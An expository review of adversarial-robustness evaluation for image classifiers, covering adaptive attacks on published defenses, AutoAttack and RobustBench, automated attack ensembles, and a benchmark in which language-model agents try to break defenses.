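In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients on purpose, whereas most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident. Each layer of a network passes its outputs through an activation function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Their replacement keeps a layer's k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. If k is 1, a layer with outputs 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20 passes on (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 0.51, the layer passes on (0, 0.51, 0) instead, and the next layer receives a very different input.

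In tests by the network's designers, it scored 50.7% on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, against 43.6% for a ReLU network trained the same way. The designers knew about BPDA but could think of no smooth substitute for the activation, and they expected errors to accumulate from layer to layer if anyone found one.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated sharply, and adversarial examples seemed to appear by chance. They then plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, many of them within a change of 0.1%. A gradient describes only the flat stretch containing the image. Similarly, on a staircase with steps 0.001 wide and 0.01 high, each step is flat, but the average slope between two points 0.06 apart is 10.

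So they measured the slope over a wider area. A standard way to do this is to draw n random changes δ with standard deviation σ, evaluate the loss L on both sides of the image, and average:

g ≈ 1/(2nσ²) · Σ δⱼ · [L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ)].

The attack used 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps, with σ equal to the full budget of 8/255. (The paper's formula averages gradients at these points, which would miss the jumps, but the surrounding text refers to finite differences.) Accuracy fell to 0.16%. Two million points per image is a lot of computation, but a claim of white-box robustness doesn't limit how much an attacker can use.

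Xiao and colleagues had checked for a standard sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, and hadn't found it. But they had tried only transfer attacks, and even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues. A black-box attack that queries the defended network directly is much stronger and would have beaten the white-box attacks.

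The obstacle to attacking a defense based on error-correcting codes was arithmetic. The defense gives each class a code word of 0s and 1s, trains a separate network to predict each digit, and picks the class whose code word is closest to the predictions, so a few networks can be wrong without changing the answer. The original paper reported 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure is impossible because colour values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier could then get more than 10% right.

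The problem was in the last few operations, where the code squeezed each output between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and, for the attack, took another logarithm. These steps are harmless in exact arithmetic, but a raw output of 20 gives a sigmoid of 1 − 0.000000002, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, and the computed slope there is zero. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the function they attacked and switched to the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This reduced accuracy to less than 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starts each, and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

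Mixup inference posed a different problem, because it mixes the input with other images at random. Before classifying a picture x, it blends it with fifteen randomly chosen pictures s that the model assigns to other classes, and averages the logits:

average over k of z(0.6x + 0.4sₖ).

Blending shrinks the attacker's change to 60% of its size, and its inventors hoped that the shift towards other pictures would disrupt what was left. Their strongest version kept about 57% accuracy under an attack they called adaptive, which ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples. Averaging the results of a failed attack rarely produces an example that works. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients through the whole blending procedure at each of 50 steps, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same model without blending had 42.5% accuracy, so nearly all of the robustness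 came from a form of adversarial training the model had already received.

In each of these cases, the attack has to cover the entire defense, except for parts that only cause numerical problems. One defense, which compresses images with a Fourier transform, was originally tested on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and the compression made them ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression in a library that computes derivatives automatically and ran a standard attack on the compression and classifier together. The attack succeeded with changes to the images no larger than an undefended network requires.

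### Choosing a loss that matches the goal

An attack can also fail because it optimizes the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If a loss isn't consistent, even a perfect optimizer may end up with an image that the model classifies correctly.

Their main example is asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense they had expected to withstand attack. It trains one detector per class to score how much an image looks like a real member of that class, and to give low scores to adversarially altered images from other classes. The system picks the class with the highest score and rejects the image if even that score is low. The defense is simple and shows no sign of masked gradients. Its inventors had designed an attack on it that maximizes the highest score among the wrong classes.

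Suppose the correct detector gives a score of 5 and the best wrong one a score of 3. One possible change to the image raises these scores to 9 and 8. Another moves them to 4 and 4.5. The attack prefers the first change, because 8 is more than 4.5, but only the second fools the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class t and maximized the gap

h_t(x′) − max over i ≠ t of h_i(x′),

where h_i is the score for class i. This gives −1 for the first change and 0.5 for the second. Once the target was clearly ahead, the attack raised its score further so that the system wouldn't reject the image. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. A second version of the defense, which combined the detectors with an ordinary classifier, fell from 30% to 11%. (In both cases the system was allowed to reject 5% of harmless images.) More steps and restarts gained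 only about one further point.

A multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn, which often helps even when the usual loss is consistent. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. Let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the first wrong class trail the correct one by 1 − 0.9δ and the second by 1 + 1.3δ. At δ = 1 the first is still 0.1 behind, and at δ = −1 the second is 0.3 ahead. The usual attack moves δ in the direction that favors whichever wrong class is closer, so if it starts anywhere above zero, it ends at δ = 1 and fails. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while one run per class always succeeds.

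Gowal and colleagues proved that the multi-targeted attack finds the best possible change for any linear model, given at least one run per wrong class and a convex set of permitted changes, such as an ℓ∞ budget. In a million random three-class examples with two starts each, the ordinary attack succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could change, but on only 92.39% when just one wrong class was within reach. Better classifiers leave fewer wrong classes within reach, so the ordinary attack is least reliable on the most robust models. There is no such proof for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues could construct cases there that favour either attack. In practice, the multi-targeted attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, almost exactly the accuracy that Croce and Hein's four attacks together later reduced it to.

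The choice among standard losses matters too. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching between losses during a single run lowered robust accuracy by about another percentage point.

Detectors make it especially hard to find a good loss, because the attacker has to fool two things at once. The obvious approach adds the two losses together with a weight between them. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe what goes wrong as perturbation waste: the attack may use up its budget fooling the detector by a huge margin while the classifier still gets the image right. They work only on whichever condition is still unmet. If a is the gradient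 for that condition and b the gradient for the other, they step along

a − (a·b / b·b) · b,

which removes the part of a that would affect the other condition. This attack broke four more detectors. One of them plants decoy weaknesses to lure attackers into making recognizable changes, and its inventors had reported an attack success rate of 2%. Bryniarski and colleagues reached 100% within the same budget, with the detector set to flag 5% of harmless images.

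Another way to fool a detector is to copy a real image. An attacker picks an ordinary picture x_t from another class and changes x until the network's inner values match:

minimize ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖² over all permitted x′,

where φ gives the values at some layer. The result looks like x to a person and like x_t to every later layer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that when researchers turned these inner values back into pictures, they got something resembling x_t. The method is called a feature adversary, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) shows that it was available as ready-made code years before the 2020 study.

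The detector in "The Odds Are Odd" adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the logits shift too much. It catches PGD's images because the classifier assigns them abnormally high confidence. It also catches images from attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because these stop right at the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by matching the adversarial image's logits to those of an ordinary image. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images. When they averaged the matching loss over the noise as well, the detector caught none. "The Odds Are Odd" had also averaged over the noise, but with the usual PGD loss, which still produced abnormally confident predictions.

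Matching another class's logits may not work against adversarially trained networks, because it is hard to do with a small change to the input. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well this detector would work on top of such a network.

### The other defenses

The table covers the eight defenses that aren't among the five worked examples, including three whose attacks are described above. Several of the original figures come from different budgets or measures, so they show each paper's claims but can't be used to rank the defenses.

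| Defense | How it works | What the new attack did | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds Are Odd | Flags images whose logits shift under noise | Copied a real image's logits | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | Scores each class by how well a model rebuilds the input | Copied a real image's inner features | Above 0% at 25/255 | 0% at 8/255 |
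| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Attacked through the compression | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels to fool it |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains each class towards a fixed point | Moved images towards another class's point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | Ran PGD on their average | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
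| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part of a recording and all of it | Fooled both transcripts together | Even unlimited attacks sometimes failed | Every attack succeeded |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | Averaged gradients over the deletions | 51.9% | 32% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Flags images too near a boundary or too far from it | Searched a line for the right distance | 8.5% or 32% of attacks succeeded at 0.1 | 0%, none detected |

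The Fourier defense's claim to withstand changes to 55 pixels of a handwritten digit was hard to believe even before anyone attacked it, because changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. The attack on the speech detector made a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the same system without the detector.

The attack on EMPIR worked even though it didn't follow the advice to use a consistent loss. EMPIR decides by majority vote, so an attacker needs to fool only two of its three networks, and a loss that averages all three isn't consistent. Tramèr and colleagues tried the averaged loss anyway because it was the simplest option, and it reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

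### Why an added defense can undo adversarial training

Many researchers combine a new defense with adversarial training and expect the gains in robustness to add up. In several cases, the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding was an early example, in 2018. The k-winners-take-all network had 0.16% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.6% for the adversarially trained network without k-winners-take-all. Asymmetrical training had 37%, which is also below what standard adversarial training achieves.

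In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) delete random pixels from an image and fill the gaps by assuming that the picture has a simple overall structure. They hoped this would destroy an attacker's fine-grained changes but keep the large shapes that people rely on. With adversarial training added, they reported 52.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, against 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same architecture. They tested the defense with BPDA for up to 1,000 steps and with two further attacks they designed. Those two left accuracy at 62.5% and 74.7%, so they were weaker than BPDA, the standard attack they were meant to improve on.

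None of these attacks averaged over the random deletions, as EOT would have done. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the BPDA attack on an adversarially trained ME-Net that used a faster way of filling the gaps. Its accuracy was 50%, close to the 51.9% that Yang and colleagues had reported for that version. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions lowered the accuracy to 32%. The slower version, which had produced the 52.8%, would have taken about ten years of processor time to train, so nobody attacked it directly. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 13% for the slow version and 15% for the fast one, which suggests that they are about equally weak.

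ME-Net's training attack was seven steps of PGD with BPDA and no averaging, the same kind of attack that left 50% accuracy when a better one left 32%. The training images were therefore much easier to classify than the worst ones within the perturbation budget, and the network never learned to resist the worst ones.

A weak training attack can do worse than teach too little. Uesato and colleagues use the word obscurity for the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a particular attack finds:

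loss under the attack = true worst-case loss − obscurity.

Adversarial training can lower the left-hand side by making the model more robust or by increasing the obscurity, which means making the attack worse at finding adversarial examples that exist. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two, so training produces whichever is easier to achieve.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained against a one-step attack can learn to produce weak attacks on themselves. In an ImageNet classifier trained this way, the loss had become sharply curved around each image, so a single gradient was a poor guide to where the loss was high. On an ordinary network, the changes found by one-step and many-step attacks had an average similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. On the trained network this fell to 0.02. The trained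 network kept 73.4% accuracy on one-step examples made from its own gradients but only 63.7% on examples made from an undefended network. This greater success of the black-box attack is a warning sign. Undefended networks also classified the trained network's own examples easily.

A defense that breaks or scrambles gradients makes this easier, because the training attack is weak from the start. That probably explains the k-winners-take-all result. The activation function kept PGD from finding adversarial examples during both training and testing, and almost no robustness remained once an attacker could find them.

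Some defenses lower robustness without any retraining. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine that adjust the image or the network at the moment of classification. All nine had reported too high a figure. Four of them sat on top of an already robust model and made it slightly worse:

| Defense, by lead inventor | Reported | Measured | Model without the defense |
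|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

Three of these losses are two points or less, so the safer reading is that the defenses added no robustness. They also required more computation, and Mao's took about 400 times as long to classify an image.

Kang's test failed because most of its "adversarial" images were unaltered. The inventors ran AutoAttack on the plain model and passed the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool a model, and the plain model was fairly robust. In a test of this method on 1,000 images, the defended model's accuracy was 60.9%. Croce and colleagues instead passed on the most damaging change they could find for every image, whether or not it had fooled the plain model, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

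### How much thirteen out of thirteen proves

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their study can't show what share of all published defenses would fail. They had suspected some from the start, such as ME-Net, which resembled defenses that others had already broken. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) mentions the selection among the reviewers' early concerns, though it recommends acceptance. One reviewer pointed out that most of the thirteen don't rely on adversarial training, so the study reveals little about the many proposed improvements to that method.

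Another objection in the paper's NeurIPS reviews (2020) is that every defense was broken with known techniques, often just PGD with better settings. The reviewer asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a carefully adapted attack. For ensemble diversity, most of the damage required no such adaptation. But someone still had to notice that the original attack hadn't converged, and the same settings would have done little against "The Odds Are Odd", where a stronger PGD attack only produces images that are easier to detect.

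Some defenses kept some of their robustness. Mixup inference was still as robust as its underlying model, and asymmetrical training kept a robustness of 37%. Tramèr and colleagues think this is close to the true figure because the defense is simple and further work on the attack gained so little. They also suggest improving the defense by training each detector on altered images of its own class, since without them it doesn't learn to keep recognizing such images.

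They explicitly decline to call the ideas worthless, and in ME-Net they found some support for one. While looking for bugs in their attack, they tried it on the classifier without the deletion and rebuilding steps. ME-Net's makers had trained this classifier in the ordinary way on rebuilt images, with no adversarial examples. An undefended network's accuracy normally falls to about 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255, but they couldn't get this one below 10%.

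## Can the testing be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen defenses they studied that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all of them. In the same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a program that runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could greatly overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without expert tuning.

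The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense and say that it isn't the ultimate attack. Low robust accuracy under AutoAttack proves that a defense is weak. High robust accuracy is less reliable evidence of strength the more often AutoAttack misses adversarial examples that an expert would have found.

### A version of PGD that sets its own step size

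Ordinary PGD requires the tester to choose a step size, and a bad choice can ruin the test, as it did for the ensemble-diversity defense. AutoAttack uses a variant called Auto-PGD, for which the tester chooses only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and shortens them when the search stops making progress. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of these is true:

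- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size alone, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best image it has found and continues from there. With a budget of 8/255, the first steps are 16/255 long, and four halvings bring them down to 1/255. The long gap before the first check gives the attack time to explore, and the shorter gaps between later checks let it refine what it has found. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, since each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move.

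Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with a robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most reliable fixed setting. When Auto-PGD lost, it was usually to PGD with a constant step of 2ε, which is a poor choice for most models. Croce and Hein suspect that the defenses in these cases mask their gradients. With steps that large, PGD acts somewhat like an informed random search, which can work better than closely following a misleading gradient.

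### A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits

Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step size. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when the logits are very large, because the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero. Defensive distillation caused this by accident, but anyone can do it deliberately by multiplying all the logits by a large number, which never changes a prediction.

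If an image has logits of 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two wrong ones, PGD has a gradient to follow, but multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gradient disappear. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had this problem without any deliberate scaling. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant before running PGD, the attack began to work.

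Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), makes such corrections unnecessary:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With logits of 500, 300 and 100 it is −200/400, which is also −0.5. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss becomes positive only when the model errs.

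DLR divides by z₁ − z₃ because dividing by z₁ − z₂ would leave the attack with nothing to improve. While the model is right, z_y is the largest logit and the highest wrong one is the second largest, so the ratio would always be −1. The numerator alone is the margin loss, which still changes with the scale of the logits. On single models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Averaged over the 43 models, Auto-PGD left 54.00% accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR.

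AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then again with a targeted form of DLR:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2).

Here t is the wrong class the attack targets. Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents the loss from getting stuck at −1 when t has the third-highest logit. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On 35 of 36 models for colour photographs, this lowered robust accuracy further than five untargeted runs from random starts, by up to 12 points.

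### Two attacks that search differently

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whatever the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and then tries to shrink the change. The attack succeeds if the final change is within ε. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so large logits don't stop it the way they stop attacks that use the cross-entropy loss.

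Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it moves the model's output scores closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. The search is inefficient, but it uses no gradients, so a defense can't defeat it merely by hiding or breaking the model's gradients.

The program counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so weak models are quicker to test than strong ones.

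### What happened to the published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 with ℓ∞ limits and 6 with ℓ2 limits. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was within 0.03 points of the original, which came from 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Some of the original figures came from only part of a test set, so the smallest differences mean little.

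Tramèr and colleagues had picked their defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their work didn't show how common such failures were. This study gives a better estimate. The claims for roughly a quarter of the models were off by more than 10 points, and most of the rest were off by less than 6. The sample still leans towards researchers who share their work, since several teams didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code.

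The corrections also changed which methods looked best. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest reported figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put them in 17th and 22nd place. A conference had rejected the first of these two papers, but the second had appeared at a leading one. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model came tenth with 44.04%. Five models with reported figures above 57% ended up below it, so a reader who trusted those papers could have replaced the 2017 method with a weaker one.

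AutoAttack itself can be checked in one case, the most robust network for handwritten digits, which came with a proof that its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so it can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. The network's inventors had measured 96.38% with their own attack.

Randomized defenses needed a modified version of the program. Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the model, as in EOT, and evaluated each change in Square Attack by its average effect. They mostly dropped FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness undoes the misclassification. In nine tests of three randomized defenses, accuracy under attack was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

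### Why one good attack isn't enough

Each of the four attacks does badly on at least one of the 49 models. The table shows each attack's worst case next to the model's accuracy under the best single attack.

| Attack | Where it did worst | It left | Best single attack left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | k-winners-take-all | 32.34% | 20.44% |
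| FAB | k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Square Attack | Ensemble diversity | 88.55% | 0.01% |

Someone who tested the Max-Mahalanobis network only with cross-entropy would have called it the most robust CIFAR-10 model ever built. Targeted DLR is the safest choice of the four, with a worst gap of about 12 points. That gap occurred on k-winners-take-all, whose output jumps as the image changes. Square Attack did best there because it needs no gradient.

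### AutoAttack against attacks built by hand

Four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand were also tested with AutoAttack. The published results are mixed, and they are hard to compare directly because the two teams often didn't test the same thing.

| Defense | AutoAttack left | Hand-built attack left | Same network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 0.16% | No |
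| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% | Unclear |
| ME-Net without it | 18.2% | 15% | Unclear |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.00% at a budget of 0.02 | 0% at 0.01 | Probably |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.00% | Under 0.5% | Unclear |

For k-winners-take-all, the difference of 18 points is not a fair measure of what an expert adds, because Croce and Hein attacked a DenseNet-121 and Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18. A better comparison uses the DenseNet alone, where running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Someone had to see from the results that Square Attack was the one worth repeating, but repeating it took no new ideas. AutoAttack had already shown that the reported 52.4% was wrong, but its own figure of 18.50% was still at least 11 points too high.

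ME-Net is harder to judge because the two teams may not have attacked the same network. Both got their adversarially trained network from the defense's inventors, but Croce and Hein compare their result with 52.8%, the figure reported for the slower version of ME-Net, while Tramèr and colleagues attacked the faster version. If the networks were the same, AutoAttack was stronger by almost six points, and the hand-built attack had stopped too early. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 test images, but the resulting standard error of about 1.4 points is too small to account for the gap. Without adversarial training, the hand-built attack was ahead by three points. Neither result supports a general claim that hand-built attacks beat AutoAttack, or the reverse.

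The ensemble-diversity and Max-Mahalanobis defenses failed under both kinds of attack. Their original tests had ordinary flaws, such as poor step sizes or an unsuitable loss, and AutoAttack does not leave those choices to the tester.

The comparison leaves out the defenses that AutoAttack is least suited to test. Five of the thirteen defenses, including the one for speech, can reject an input as suspicious, and none of AutoAttack's losses includes a term for evading a detector.

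The clearest case of an expert's attack beating an automated one is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 11.3% under the hand-built attack. Its randomness and spiky loss surface hinder both gradient attacks and random search.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

AutoAttack's blind spots shaped the public leaderboard built around it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with fixed budgets, and they admit only models that a standard attack can test reliably. They exclude three kinds:

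- **Models whose gradients are mostly zero**, for example because they round their inputs. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, but has to choose the approximation for each defense, which is difficult to standardize.
- **Models that make random choices when they classify.** EOT often helps, but not always enough. The prediction for one image can also change from run to run, so even the meaning of robust accuracy is different.
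- **Models that run an optimization loop before answering.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very expensive or impractical, and attackers usually need losses made by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds, unless they come with a proof, often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also admit that the rules could bias the leaderboard, and they promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test. The later study of nine test-time defenses found that all of them had reported figures that were too high, which suggests the caution was justified. But the rules would also keep a randomized defense that works out of the main ranking, so the absence of a randomized defense there doesn't indicate its quality.

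A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the developers may share privately. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can list a model temporarily based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the model.

The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, where the result of a successful adaptive attack replaces AutoAttack's figure. For ordinary adversarially trained models, the two figures are usually close. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added a multi-targeted attack.

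AutoAttack also prints a warning when its result may be unreliable. It does so if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the three gradient attacks had left, since a black-box attack shouldn't beat white-box ones. Croce and colleagues added this check after seeing the k-winners-take-all result, and that model was the only one on their leaderboard to trigger it. The check can't help when all the attacks fail together. Randomness can cause this: on one of the randomized defenses that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left 78.61% of images correctly classified when Auto-PGD left less than 50%. If the gradients had been bad as well, there would have been no discrepancy to notice. (Separate warnings tell users when a model breaks the entry rules.)

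In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. Its scores still come from AutoAttack.

### Letting a program choose the attacks

Croce and Hein put their four attacks together by judgment. Other researchers have automated that choice as well. An early method, Composite Adversarial Attack, searches for a chain of attacks in which each starts from the previous one's output. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use a simpler method called AutoAE, which runs the attacks separately. It starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever attack, run for whichever number of steps, gives the most for its cost:

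gain = (newly broken images as a share of all images) / (number of steps added).

Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 10 steps and attack B breaks 45 in 50 steps. AutoAE picks A first because it breaks 4 images per step, compared with 0.9 for B. If B would break only 10 of the remaining 60 images in its 50 steps, and a third attack would break 6 in 10 steps, AutoAE picks the third attack next.

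This works because each new attack has fewer images left to break, so its benefit can only shrink as the list grows. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that AutoAE's list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the success rate of the best possible list with the same number of steps. The guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the list. It also compares the list only with others drawn from the same pool of attacks, so it doesn't account for adversarial examples that no attack in the pool can find.

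They built one list for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defenses. The lists did at least as well as AutoAttack and Composite Adversarial Attack in all but one case. In 29 cases they gave a lower robust accuracy than any found before. RobustBench's entry rules had already excluded the defenses most likely to need a special attack, so these results are evidence about ordinary networks.

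Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single budget in the first place. Two models can swap places when ε changes, and AutoAttack gives no indication of how its result would look at another budget. They combine attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, as FAB does. One set of runs then gives the robust accuracy at every budget:

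robust accuracy at ε = share of images whose smallest known adversarial change is larger than ε.

If the smallest known changes that fool a model on five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.035, 0.05 and 0.06, its robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 0.031 and 40% at 0.04. Scionis and colleagues used a method much like AutoAE's to decide how many queries to give each attack. They chose the mix on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

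At AutoAttack's budgets, the results depend on which norm limits the size of the change to the input. With 12,000 queries under ℓ2, the new mix did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 new models and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the new mix and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, which most CIFAR-10 claims use, the new mix matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. So for networks with usable gradients, AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, still gives about the lowest ℓ∞ robust accuracy that standard attacks can reach.

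The objection to testing at a single perturbation budget is stronger under ℓ2. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget ε, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places, though they found only one pair that swapped order above the standard budget.

They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new defense already looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, the tester can reject it, since more queries can only make it look weaker. This reasoning is sound if the established defense's robustness figure is accurate, but that figure is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new defense's.

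The new mix would be a worse test of defenses that mask gradients, because all its attacks follow gradients and it has no counterpart to Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't test such defenses fairly and propose adding black-box attacks later.

### Agents that read the defense and attack it

None of these programs reads a defense's code, forms a hypothesis about why the original test failed, and writes a new loss to match. Those tasks make up Tramèr and colleagues' procedure, and a language-model agent can attempt them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on it, had also led the 2020 study, in which they said the work could not be automated.

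The agent gets a paper describing a defense, along with working code, and has to produce adversarial images within a perturbation budget. The score is how many of these images the defended model still classifies correctly, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

To collect the defenses, Carlini and colleagues searched nearly all of 612,495 research papers from a ten-year period. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 possible defenses, and a manual check left 211 distinct ones with public code. The researchers included few variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would usually work on the others. Most of the 211 failed to run even after hours of work, often because they depended on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. A second set has 24 defenses from a self-study course, which rewrote ideas from the literature to make them as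 easy to analyze as possible.

Agents did far better on the course exercises than on the researchers' original code:

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

These figures come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, presented in 2025. In the first version, from March 2025, the best result on real defenses was 21%. The two Claude models scored nearly the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses as the other. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in working with long, untidy and poorly documented programs than in knowing how attacks work.

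No one appears to have published scores for models released in 2026. Coding agents have improved a lot since Opus 4, so the best ones could probably score well above 37% now.

A higher score would need careful interpretation. Some of the defenses have published attacks that a model may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues found that giving agents the relevant attack paper didn't help much, but a more capable agent might make better use of it. Some defenses can also be broken without using gradients, which takes less insight than the benchmark is meant to measure. Breaking a benchmark entry doesn't always refute the original claim, because the team sometimes used a simplified version of the defense or settings that weren't the best.

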